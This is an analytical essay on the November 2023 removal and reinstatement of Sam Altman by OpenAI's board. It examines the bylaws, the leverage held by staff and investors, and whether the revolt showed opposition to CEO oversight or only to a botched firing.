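# The November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis as Evidence on Employee and Investor Support for Checks on a CEO

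## The company, its board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders. Over the next few days nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him gave up their seats. The dismissal (hereafter "the removal") is the most prominent attempt so far by a board to dismiss the head of a leading AI company. People with opposite views of AI governance cite it as evidence of what employees and investors will tolerate.

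Most of the 2023 reporting relied on unnamed sources. Emails, text messages and sworn testimony later became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another founder, accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the organisation's nonprofit mission. The case did not produce a ruling on Altman's removal. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it did not reach his allegations, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). GeekWire, whose reporters read more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

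### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit charity with no shares. Its founding certificate forbids the use of its income or assets to benefit any private person. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a capped-profit company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit while the charity kept control. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for the first investors at 100 times the money they put in, with anything above that going to the charity. The cap was so generous that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that July she was not sure it was "terribly constraining", in an email that GeekWire found among the exhibits.

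*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, by the law professors Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), traces the chain of entities through which control ran. The charity owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the capped-profit partnership as its general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profits but do not manage. OpenAI GP LLC also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held its stake. Whoever controlled the charity's board therefore controlled all of these entities. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came before profit, and the subsidiary's operating agreement included advice to investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

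OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's board owed its legal duties to that mission and had no duty to investors to protect the value of their shares. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, OpenAI's investors could not vote to replace the directors, as Fortune (2023) explained during the crisis.

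Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money at that point, so it could block such a decision alone. The reported examples do not include the choice of chief executive, and the board did not consult Microsoft before firing Sam Altman.

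OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Its 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Fortune (2023) overstated the restriction when it reported that no director could hold a financial interest. OpenAI's announcement of the removal made that claim only for the independent directors, and the lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* later questioned one of the other directors about the equity he held.

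Altman himself presented the board's power as a safeguard. In June 2023 he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023) quoted the remark in WIRED after the board tried to remove him.

### Four votes out of six

The charity's bylaws, filed with the state of California as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), explain why so few people could remove Altman. The directors were also the charity's "members", the body that elects and removes directors. A majority of the members could remove a director at any time, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting or warning anyone.

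Ordinary board business, which included dismissing the chief executive, was harder to do quietly. The board could act in writing only if every director agreed. Otherwise it had to hold a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to each director, and get the votes of a majority of those present. The chief executive served "at the pleasure of the Board", which could remove him without giving a reason.

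Four of the six directors could therefore dismiss Altman as chief executive without warning, even though he and an ally held the other two board seats. Acting as members, the four had a majority and could remove the other two from the board in writing. They would then be the whole board and could dismiss him by unanimous written agreement. They could instead have called a meeting and won the vote by four to two, but Altman would have had two days to prepare.

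This reconstruction relies on the 2017 filing, but OpenAI must have amended at least one clause since then, because the filing allows no more than seven directors and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published the week of the crisis, also describes the 2016 bylaws as letting a majority add or remove directors.

At the start of 2023, the board had nine directors, so the same four people would have been one vote short of a majority. Three directors left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, another technology investor; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody replaced them, leaving six directors. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called that an unusually small number for a company with a reported value of $80 billion.

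Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independents needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever supplied it. In October 2025 testimony, posted as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he described discussions with only the three independents and a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he had written at their request.

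Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained and three made a majority. When Sutskever soon changed his mind, the other three still had enough votes to uphold Altman's removal.

### From Friday to Tuesday night

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they wanted her to take over as interim chief executive. Around noon Pacific time the next day, they told Altman he was being removed, and OpenAI announced it immediately. Murati had called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

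OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no other reason and no examples. It also said that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job and report to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers also resigned.

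On Saturday the company's managers tried to calm the staff but made the removal harder to understand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) is a running log of that weekend's reports. According to one, the directors agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and bring Altman back, then hesitated and missed the staff's 5 p.m. deadline. According to another, investors planned to press the board by threatening lawsuits and the loss of Microsoft's computing power. Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

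Altman and Brockman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was among the executives arguing for their return. That night the board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. This gave the staff an outside option, a job they could take if they left OpenAI.

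By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Other counts from those days differ slightly. The signatories had no say in who sat on the board, but they could take their skills elsewhere. Sutskever signed the letter after publicly apologising for his part in Altman's removal. Some venture capital investors looked into legal action. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Nadella said he was open to Altman returning to OpenAI if it fixed its governance problems.

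The remaining three directors did not give in immediately. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told reporters that the board was ready to test whether the staff would really quit, but it never did. Shear, whom the board had appointed, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. After discussing candidates with Microsoft's leaders by text message, Altman proposed a new board on Tuesday. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle that night.

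### The settlement

The agreement became official a week later, with Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*). Altman returned as chief executive, Brockman went back to running the company alongside him, and Murati resumed her post as chief technology officer. The board changed as follows.

| | Position | Voted for the removal | On the board after the settlement |
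|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | No |
| Greg Brockman | President | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | No |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Policy researcher | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Not yet a director | Yes, as chair |
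| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Not yet a director | Yes |

Altman's victory was not quite total, as the table shows. He and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the new three-member board. Altman also agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct, according to IoT World Today's *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO*. Altman and Taylor confirmed the investigation in messages to staff on 29 November, and promised a larger board with a non-voting observer from Microsoft. On 8 December Taylor named the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended in March 2024.

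However, Aprill and colleagues judged the two new directors "presumably friendlier" to Altman and to the employees' interests than those they replaced.

After the settlement, the nonprofit board still had legal control of the company, and investors still had no vote. The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI completed the restructuring that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced. The business arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. According to Taylor, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control of it.

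Under the bylaws, only directors could elect or remove directors, so nobody outside the board had the legal power to reverse the firing, and the old board had to take part in its own replacement. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the board eventually agreed to resign and restore Altman. Economists and political scientists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. The nonprofit board had formal authority throughout, but the philosopher Toby Ord told WIRED, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power within the company and Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. They thought this was true whether or not the directors had judged him correctly.

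### Checks on a chief executive, and three questions about this one

A check on a CEO is someone else's power to question, limit or remove the chief executive, and the use of that power. OpenAI's directors held these powers on paper. Any director could inspect the charity's books, the chief executive ran the business subject to the board's control, and the board could dismiss him without cause. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in 2026, described overseeing the officers and choosing and evaluating the chief executive as a nonprofit board's normal work. Piedmont Exedra reported that he told the court it is appropriate for a board to discharge a chief executive who it finds is not advancing the mission.

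The definition includes the use of the power because people may agree to a check in writing and then resist it when it is used. OpenAI's investors and employees had signed agreements accepting the nonprofit's control long before the board dismissed Sam Altman.

Arguments about November 2023 tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the board was justified in removing the CEO, whether it carried out the removal well, and whether employees and investors support this kind of check on a CEO.

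Whether the dismissal was justified depends on what Altman had done and on how much a board should tolerate. The public had little information about the board's reasons, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still called "speculative and vague" two months later. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, the WilmerHale review found that the board had acted in good faith but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding does not mean the directors were wrong, though people often read it that way, because a board with the right to dismiss a chief executive without cause can do so even when his conduct does not require it.

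There is much less disagreement about how the board carried out the dismissal. The same review found that the directors had not foreseen some of the instability that followed. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". But how well the board handled the dismissal does not show whether it had good grounds.

The last question, about support, is the hardest to answer from events, as Sutskever's own conduct illustrates. In the autumn of 2023 he thought termination was the appropriate response to what he had seen of Altman, and he voted for it. Three days later he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He has testified that he then believed letting OpenAI be destroyed would go against its mission. Reading his signature as confidence in Altman, or as opposition to boards that can dismiss chief executives, would be a mistake. Most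 of the staff did not have his evidence. He testified that, before sending his memo to the directors, he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI except probably Murati, the source of most or all of its screenshots. Employees could sign the letter whether they thought Altman had misled the board, thought he had done nothing wrong, or wanted a stronger board than the one that had just acted.

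## The view that staff and investors punish attempts to check a CEO

Some people conclude from the events of November 2023 that employees and investors with enough leverage will punish a board that tries to check a powerful CEO, and that other boards will have noticed. The staff who signed the letter may have had many motives, but on this view the motives hardly matter, because the board gave way within five days of dismissing its chief executive.

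Some journalists drew this lesson at once. The morning after the agreement, Meyer (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, "Looks like the money won." Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described a dark day for Silicon Valley, when the rich and powerful "used their might to crush" people who would not pursue technology recklessly.

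Former director Helen Toner gave a more detailed version in a May 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the directors expected Altman to "pull out all the stops" if he had any inkling of their plans, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. After the removal, she said, people inside OpenAI heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. She added that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified in 2026 that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

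Toner and McCauley also wrote an article for The Economist in May 2024, under a headline saying that AI firms "mustn't govern themselves". The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite the article as a source on the loss of "senior safety-focused talent" after Altman's return. Both women lost their board seats in the settlement, which gives them a reason to blame the balance of power rather than their own handling of the crisis. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded to Toner's interview by pointing out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman back.

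### Legal control, and control of what could leave

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, gave the distinction between formal and real authority its standard form. In their model, a principal (here, the board) has the legal right to choose between projects, and an agent (the chief executive) studies the same projects. If the principal has found out which project is best, she picks it. If she has not, she does best to approve whatever the agent recommends, as long as their interests are not too opposed. The agent then has real authority, although the principal still has the legal right to choose.

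Suppose, for illustration, that a board can judge 20% of decisions for itself and the chief executive can judge 90%. The board decides 20% of the time. It depends on him for the other 80%, and he can judge 90% of those, so in effect he decides 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough to act.

Toner's complaint about Altman fits this model well. She described a CEO as a board's "main source of information" about the company, and said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In October 2023, two executives told them about their own experiences with Altman and sent them screenshots and other documents. The board could now judge him for itself and used its formal authority to remove him, but it still lost.

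So a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. People who hold this view argue that real authority also comes from control over resources that can leave, a source that Aghion and Tirole's basic model omits. The nonprofit board legally controlled OpenAI, but it could not make researchers stay or investors put in more money, and the company ran on Microsoft's computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

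That remark appears in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review that makes the fullest legal argument for this view. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. In their account, the pressure comes from shareholders, each of whom has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome. Even shareholders with a conscience will therefore sell to a bidder who plans to make the company more profitable and more harmful. Managers who want to keep control adopt that strategy themselves before a bidder arrives.

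The chapter argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic limited shareholders' power but overlooked a worse danger when they gave equity to employees and to the large technology companies that supplied their computing power. It calls these groups "superstakeholders". They want profit, as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing. The chapter says that when OpenAI's board acted against Altman, the board had "little choice but to acquiesce or risk the destruction of the ...".

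The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. But its claim about leverage is stronger than its claim about greed and does not depend on it, because staff could withdraw their labour whether they wanted money, admired Altman or feared for their jobs.

The governance scholar Roberto Tallarita reached a similar conclusion in a December 2023 article. According to a review in Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, the article showed how inadequate the usual tools of corporate governance are for AI. Fried and Reiter quote his warning that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs a lot of cash.

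Formal titles did not determine who had real authority at OpenAI either. Toner said in her deposition that Mira Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, had been waiting to see who would prevail and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* highlighted the remark in its coverage of the trial. If Toner is right, the board had appointed the person best placed to hold the staff together but could not count on her to use that influence on its behalf.

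### Exit and voice

Another economist, Albert Hirschman, wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain or press for change from inside, which he called voice. Voice carries more weight when the people using it could plausibly leave. The two executives who went to the directors in October used voice against Altman in private. The letter was also voice, but its more than 700 signatories threatened to leave. Investors, who had no vote on the board, also had to rely on what they could withhold.

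Hirschman also noticed that when exit is easy, the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses their voice. Something similar had already happened at OpenAI. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) recounts that 11 employees left in 2020 because they thought the company was moving away from safety-minded research, and they founded Anthropic. Lostri and colleagues find the number of signatures on the letter more remarkable because so many cautious people had left. By Hirschman's reasoning, those departures make the number less surprising, since a company that has lost many of its most cautious employees should be more united behind a chief executive who wants to move fast. The 2023 staff were therefore not a representative sample of AI researchers' views on boards.

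### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows when an exit threat should stop a board. Suppose the directors score the company by how well it serves their mission. It scores 60 with the chief executive in place and 100 without him if the staff stay. If he goes and the staff follow him, the emptied company scores 10. Call the chance of a mass exit *p*. The expected score after a removal is then

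100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*.

This is more than 60 only if *p* is below 4/9, or about 44%. At a 20% chance of mass exit, the removal is worth 82, so the directors should go ahead. At 90%, it is worth 19, so they should keep him.

The same arithmetic applies after the dismissal if the board can still reverse it. Directors who put the chance at 20% on Friday and 90% on Monday could sensibly dismiss a CEO and then take him back, as long as his return seemed better than 19. If they made a mistake, it was in Friday's estimate.

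A matching job offer from another company raises *p*, because staff can leave without risking unemployment. OpenAI's staff had such an offer from Microsoft, and it was probably not their only outside option. According to Courthouse News, Satya Nadella testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

If the directors instead score an emptied company at 70 rather than 10, the expected score after a removal becomes 100 − 30*p*, which is never less than 70. Removal then beats keeping the CEO even if every employee is certain to leave, so the threat to leave gives the directors no reason to keep the CEO. With the other two scores fixed, whether removal is better depends on the score for an emptied company as follows.

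| Score of the emptied company | Removal pays if the chance of mass exit is |
|---|---|
| 10 | below 44% |
| 40 | below 67% |
| 50 | below 80% |
| 70 | anything, even 100% |

OpenAI's board owed its duty to a mission, so a score of 70 is less perverse than it would be for an ordinary business. Directors who believe a company is dangerous under its present leader may prefer that it not exist. In an exchange that Fried and Reiter take from The New York Times, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board during the crisis that its duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Given these numbers, a board that believed this should have been impossible to coerce.

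Microsoft's offer helps explain why the board gave in anyway. If OpenAI's researchers had left for different employers, the work might have slowed or stopped. If they had moved to Microsoft together, they would have continued the same work outside the nonprofit's control. A week after the crisis, Lostri and colleagues argued that the board had nearly sent Altman from a company with some checks on him to one that would encourage him to build as fast as possible. A matching job offer can therefore both raise the chance of a mass exit and cut the score of the emptied company from 70 to 10, which restores the 44% threshold.

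Toner described both effects in her testimony in May 2026. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). This is the best direct evidence for the bargaining account because Toner was one of the people who had to decide, but she was defending that decision two and a half years later.

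In June 2026, Murati told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would very probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). She had worked for his return, so she has her own reasons to believe this. The board never tested the staff's threat to leave. The example also treats a mass exit as all or nothing, when half the staff might have stayed.

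If this account is right, giving boards more legal power will not help much, since OpenAI's board already had plenty. Lostri and colleagues take no position on whether AI needs regulating, but they argue that if society decides it does, government will have to make the rules, because they see no credible way for AI companies to commit to moving slowly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers changing what employees own, for instance by giving them more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. That might make staff less likely to walk out when a board acts on safety grounds. But somebody would have to measure safety, shares that pay out after three years do little about dangers that may take decades to appear, and skilled researchers could join a rival that attached no such conditions.

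### The effect on other boards

The deterrence claim applies the same reasoning to directors who have not yet tried to remove anyone. If OpenAI's experience leads them to put the chance of a mass exit above their own threshold, they will keep a chief executive they would otherwise have dismissed, even if nobody has punished them.

Some published predictions are close to this claim but differ from it. Lostri and colleagues expected talent, and perhaps venture funding, to move away from companies with boards like OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose directors who can override investors and whom investors cannot remove. They rely on two cases, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, in which they think the directors harmed or endangered investors and set back their own mission. These predictions concern whether companies will create strong boards,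 whereas deterrence concerns whether boards that can already remove a CEO will be afraid to do so. The question came up again in November 2026, when Anthropic went public with its founders holding 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and a trust entitled to appoint most of the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalled Altman's firing and asked who at such a company "actually gets to say no".

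How far a single failed removal should move a board depends on how much evidence the board already had. The directors in the example began with a 20% estimate. If they had based it on ten comparable removals, two of which led to a mass exit, adding OpenAI makes it three out of eleven, or 27%, and they would still go ahead. If their estimate had only the weight of a single case, it would rise to 60% and they would not. They would go ahead only if the earlier estimate had the weight of at least three cases.

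Directors of leading AI companies are probably closer to guessing, since they have had almost no comparable removals to learn from. They can also see why the threat worked at OpenAI, and a director whose own company depends on scarce researchers with valuable shares, and on a large technology company for computing power, does not need many more examples to be worried. So one case could be enough to deter some boards. But ordinary companies often replace their chief executives, and a director who counts those cases as comparable will hardly change their estimate. The conclusion is also weaker because the calculation treats OpenAI as a mass exit, when the staff only threatened to leave.

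Showing that deterrence has happened is harder. Outsiders can't see a board privately decide against a removal, and years without removals could also mean that directors were happy with their chief executives. Minutes or testimony would settle the question for a company if they showed that its directors had dropped a planned dismissal for fear of a walkout. Fried and Reiter, who acknowledge how few cases they have, offer a forecast rather than evidence of this kind.

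Fear of resistance can also hurt a board that does act. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, published days after the settlement, reported that the directors expected Altman to muster "enormous resources" against them, so they hurried and failed to plan for what came next. If so, some of the board's clumsiness was a result of Altman's power. But this is only a partial excuse. The forum post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* points out that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak, which was enough time to prepare clear statements and ask the complaining executives to go on the record.

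The punishment was also only partial. According to Platformer, Altman's side first demanded that every director resign, and the board won concessions, including a say in choosing the new directors, by holding out for a few days. Platformer judged that Altman got a worse deal on Tuesday than he had on the day the board fired him. A director elsewhere who studied those terms might conclude that even a failed attempt to remove a CEO can win concessions.

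## The view that they rejected this firing, not oversight itself

Many people who followed the crisis think OpenAI's staff and investors opposed only this check on Sam Altman. A board that reads November 2023 as a warning assumes they opposed any check on him. Two separate arguments support the narrower view. The procedural argument is that the board acted badly, because it gave no specific reasons, warned nobody and had no plan for the days that followed. The legitimacy argument is that no shareholder, outside member or voter could remove the four directors who fired him. The remedy depends on which argument is right. The same four directors could have kept their power by using it better if the problem was procedure, but even a flawless dismissal by them would have deserved resistance if the problem was legitimacy.

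### An unexplained dismissal

Satya Nadella criticised how the board handled the firing when he testified under oath in May 2026. He agreed that a lack of candour, the board's stated reason, would be grounds to fire a CEO, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. When Musk's lawyers asked why he had supported Altman anyway, he said he had repeatedly asked the directors why they fired him and they "never gave me a specific answer". He called the episode "amateur city". People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* quotes him as saying the explanation he did get "didn't sort of suffice", given that Microsoft had invested in the company and worked closely with it. Without a fuller explanation, he also wondered aloud about "jealousies", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI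 ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* recorded.

Nadella had good reason to make the directors look incompetent and his own support for Altman look sensible when he testified, because Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its mission. But he had made the same complaint before the trial. On the Monday of the crisis, he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" (Fortune, 2023).

Altman described the same silence, testifying that the board told him little beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). In his deposition, Ilya Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. He told the jury in May 2026 that the directors had also received legal advice that "wasn't very good". He had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". His testimony counts for more here than Nadella's or Altman's because he was criticising a decision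 he had helped to make.

Because the directors said so little, other people explained the decision for them. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written on the Monday, recounts these explanations in order. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was needed to make sure AGI benefits humanity, which some employees took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap then ruled out malfeasance and safety as reasons in his memo. On Sunday evening Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, also ruled out any specific disagreement over safety, but didn't give the real reason. Platformer judged that the combined effect was "to all but exonerate Altman".

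The procedural argument is mainly that a revolt against a badly botched removal is weak evidence of what employees believe about oversight, because even those who support it will join if the board botches the removal badly enough. In an invented example, an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a company's staff support oversight or oppose it. Opponents would revolt against a botched removal 95% of the time and supporters 80% of the time. After seeing a revolt, the observer should put the chance that the staff are opponents at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, barely above the initial 50%. If the board had run the removal well, supporters might have revolted only 20% of the time, and the same revolt would have raised the figure to 83%.

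The result in that example depends mostly on the 80% figure, which is open to dispute. Supporters of oversight could respond to a botched removal by demanding an explanation instead of threatening to quit. If only 30% of them would revolt, the observer should end up at 76%.

Even at 80%, the argument removes a reason to think that staff oppose oversight but gives no reason to think they support it. People who think the board was clumsy also tend to conclude that Altman had done nothing wrong. Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, attributes both opinions to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who wrote that "a clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". He replies that later evidence has favoured the board's complaint about Altman's candour. Swisher could be right that the board was clumsy even if Marcus is right about the complaint.

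### Secrecy before the removal and silence after it

Some of the procedural faults were hard to avoid. Governance experts interviewed for *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s response to the OpenAI board debacle* (MacLellan, 2023) said they could not judge whether the board was right to fire Altman, but several criticised it for doing so on a Friday-afternoon video call without the board's chair. The chair, Greg Brockman, was Altman's closest ally, so inviting him would have meant warning Altman. Sutskever testified that he kept his memo from Altman because, if Altman had learned of the directors' discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Helen Toner said in the interview transcribed by Transformer that, before firing Altman, the directors had already been trying to set up better structures and processes at board level.

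Nadella also testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. This demand concerns who the board should answer to as much as it concerns courtesy. A rule that directors must warn the chief executive, include his ally and call his main investor would protect the chief executives who are hardest to remove.

But the need for secrecy ended when the board told Altman he was fired. After that, the directors could have given examples to Nadella, Shear and OpenAI's executives, in private if necessary. Toner's later testimony, reported by Fortune (2026), suggests why they struggled to do so. She said the directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", and a pattern is harder to convey in a phone call than one outrageous act. Still, they had a 52-page memo full of examples, whatever its quality.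 The procedural argument is therefore much stronger against the board's silence after the removal than against its earlier secrecy.

Toner's testimony also makes it harder to separate this firing from oversight in general. The pattern she described involved Altman's honesty and candour, but also his "resistance of board oversight". After leaving the board, she wrote that the decision had been about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company", as Fortune (2023) reported. If the directors were right, people who demanded his return were taking a side in a dispute about oversight, even if they thought they were objecting only to a discourteous and poorly planned firing.

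Platformer doubted that procedure decided the outcome. Its article severely criticised the board's communication, but concluded that the board was never going to win a fight with Altman "even if it had communicated its position effectively". Platformer made that judgement in the middle of the crisis, before the directors had won any concessions.

### Directors whom nobody else could remove

The legitimacy argument would apply even if the board had made no mistakes. OpenAI's directors elected one another, whereas many charities have a wider membership that can vote directors out. The mission's beneficiary was "all of humanity", which cannot vote or complain to the board. Yet the board had the power to fire Altman or, as the reporter Ellen Huet put it in the podcast episode *OpenAI Part 5*, "to dissolve the whole company".

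No one had given the four directors a mandate to fire Altman in November either. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came about only because several directors left in quick succession. On this argument, the future of a company with 770 employees should not depend on which directors happen to resign.

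The directors' conduct that weekend adds to the case. According to Sutskever's deposition, they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it and described the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Whatever the merits of the idea, it is alarming that four people could discuss handing the company to a competitor over a weekend, with nobody else entitled to a say.

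According to the legitimacy argument, the staff and investors were themselves the check. By threatening to withdraw their work and money, they forced out directors whom nobody else could dismiss. Staff have since used their influence against Brockman, one of the leaders they had defended. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to report a dispute in which he gave way to employees. So the staff's power is not merely an extension of Altman's.

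The claim that four directors could end the company needs some qualification, since Microsoft could block a merger or a dissolution of the business arm. On their own, the directors could dismiss the chief executive and refuse to take him back, even if the company's employees left. The most quoted exchange of the crisis was about whether they would have been entitled to do that.

### "Consistent with the mission"

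Toner was the director who told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that she was responding to their warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. He remembered her saying "something to the effect of that it is consistent", but thought she had put it even more directly.

Toner described the context of the remark differently in a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal. She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the removal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal duties of care and loyalty) if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic" and said she had replied that even the company's destruction might fit the mission. According to The Decoder, she argued in the same interview that OpenAI's for-profit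 arm was not "by definition" necessary to the nonprofit's mission.

The two accounts are compatible, since the meeting could have included both the disagreement Sutskever remembered about what the mission required and the legal threat Toner remembered. The remark sounds callous if Toner volunteered it to a room of anxious executives, but it sounds like a correction if she was answering a lawyer who had just said that her duty was to keep the company alive.

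The correction was sound. The directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose, and OpenAI's 2018 charter did not tie that purpose to the company's survival. Under the charter, the mission also counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. By that standard, talking to Anthropic was less outlandish than it looked to the staff, although neither company was claiming to be close to AGI in 2023.

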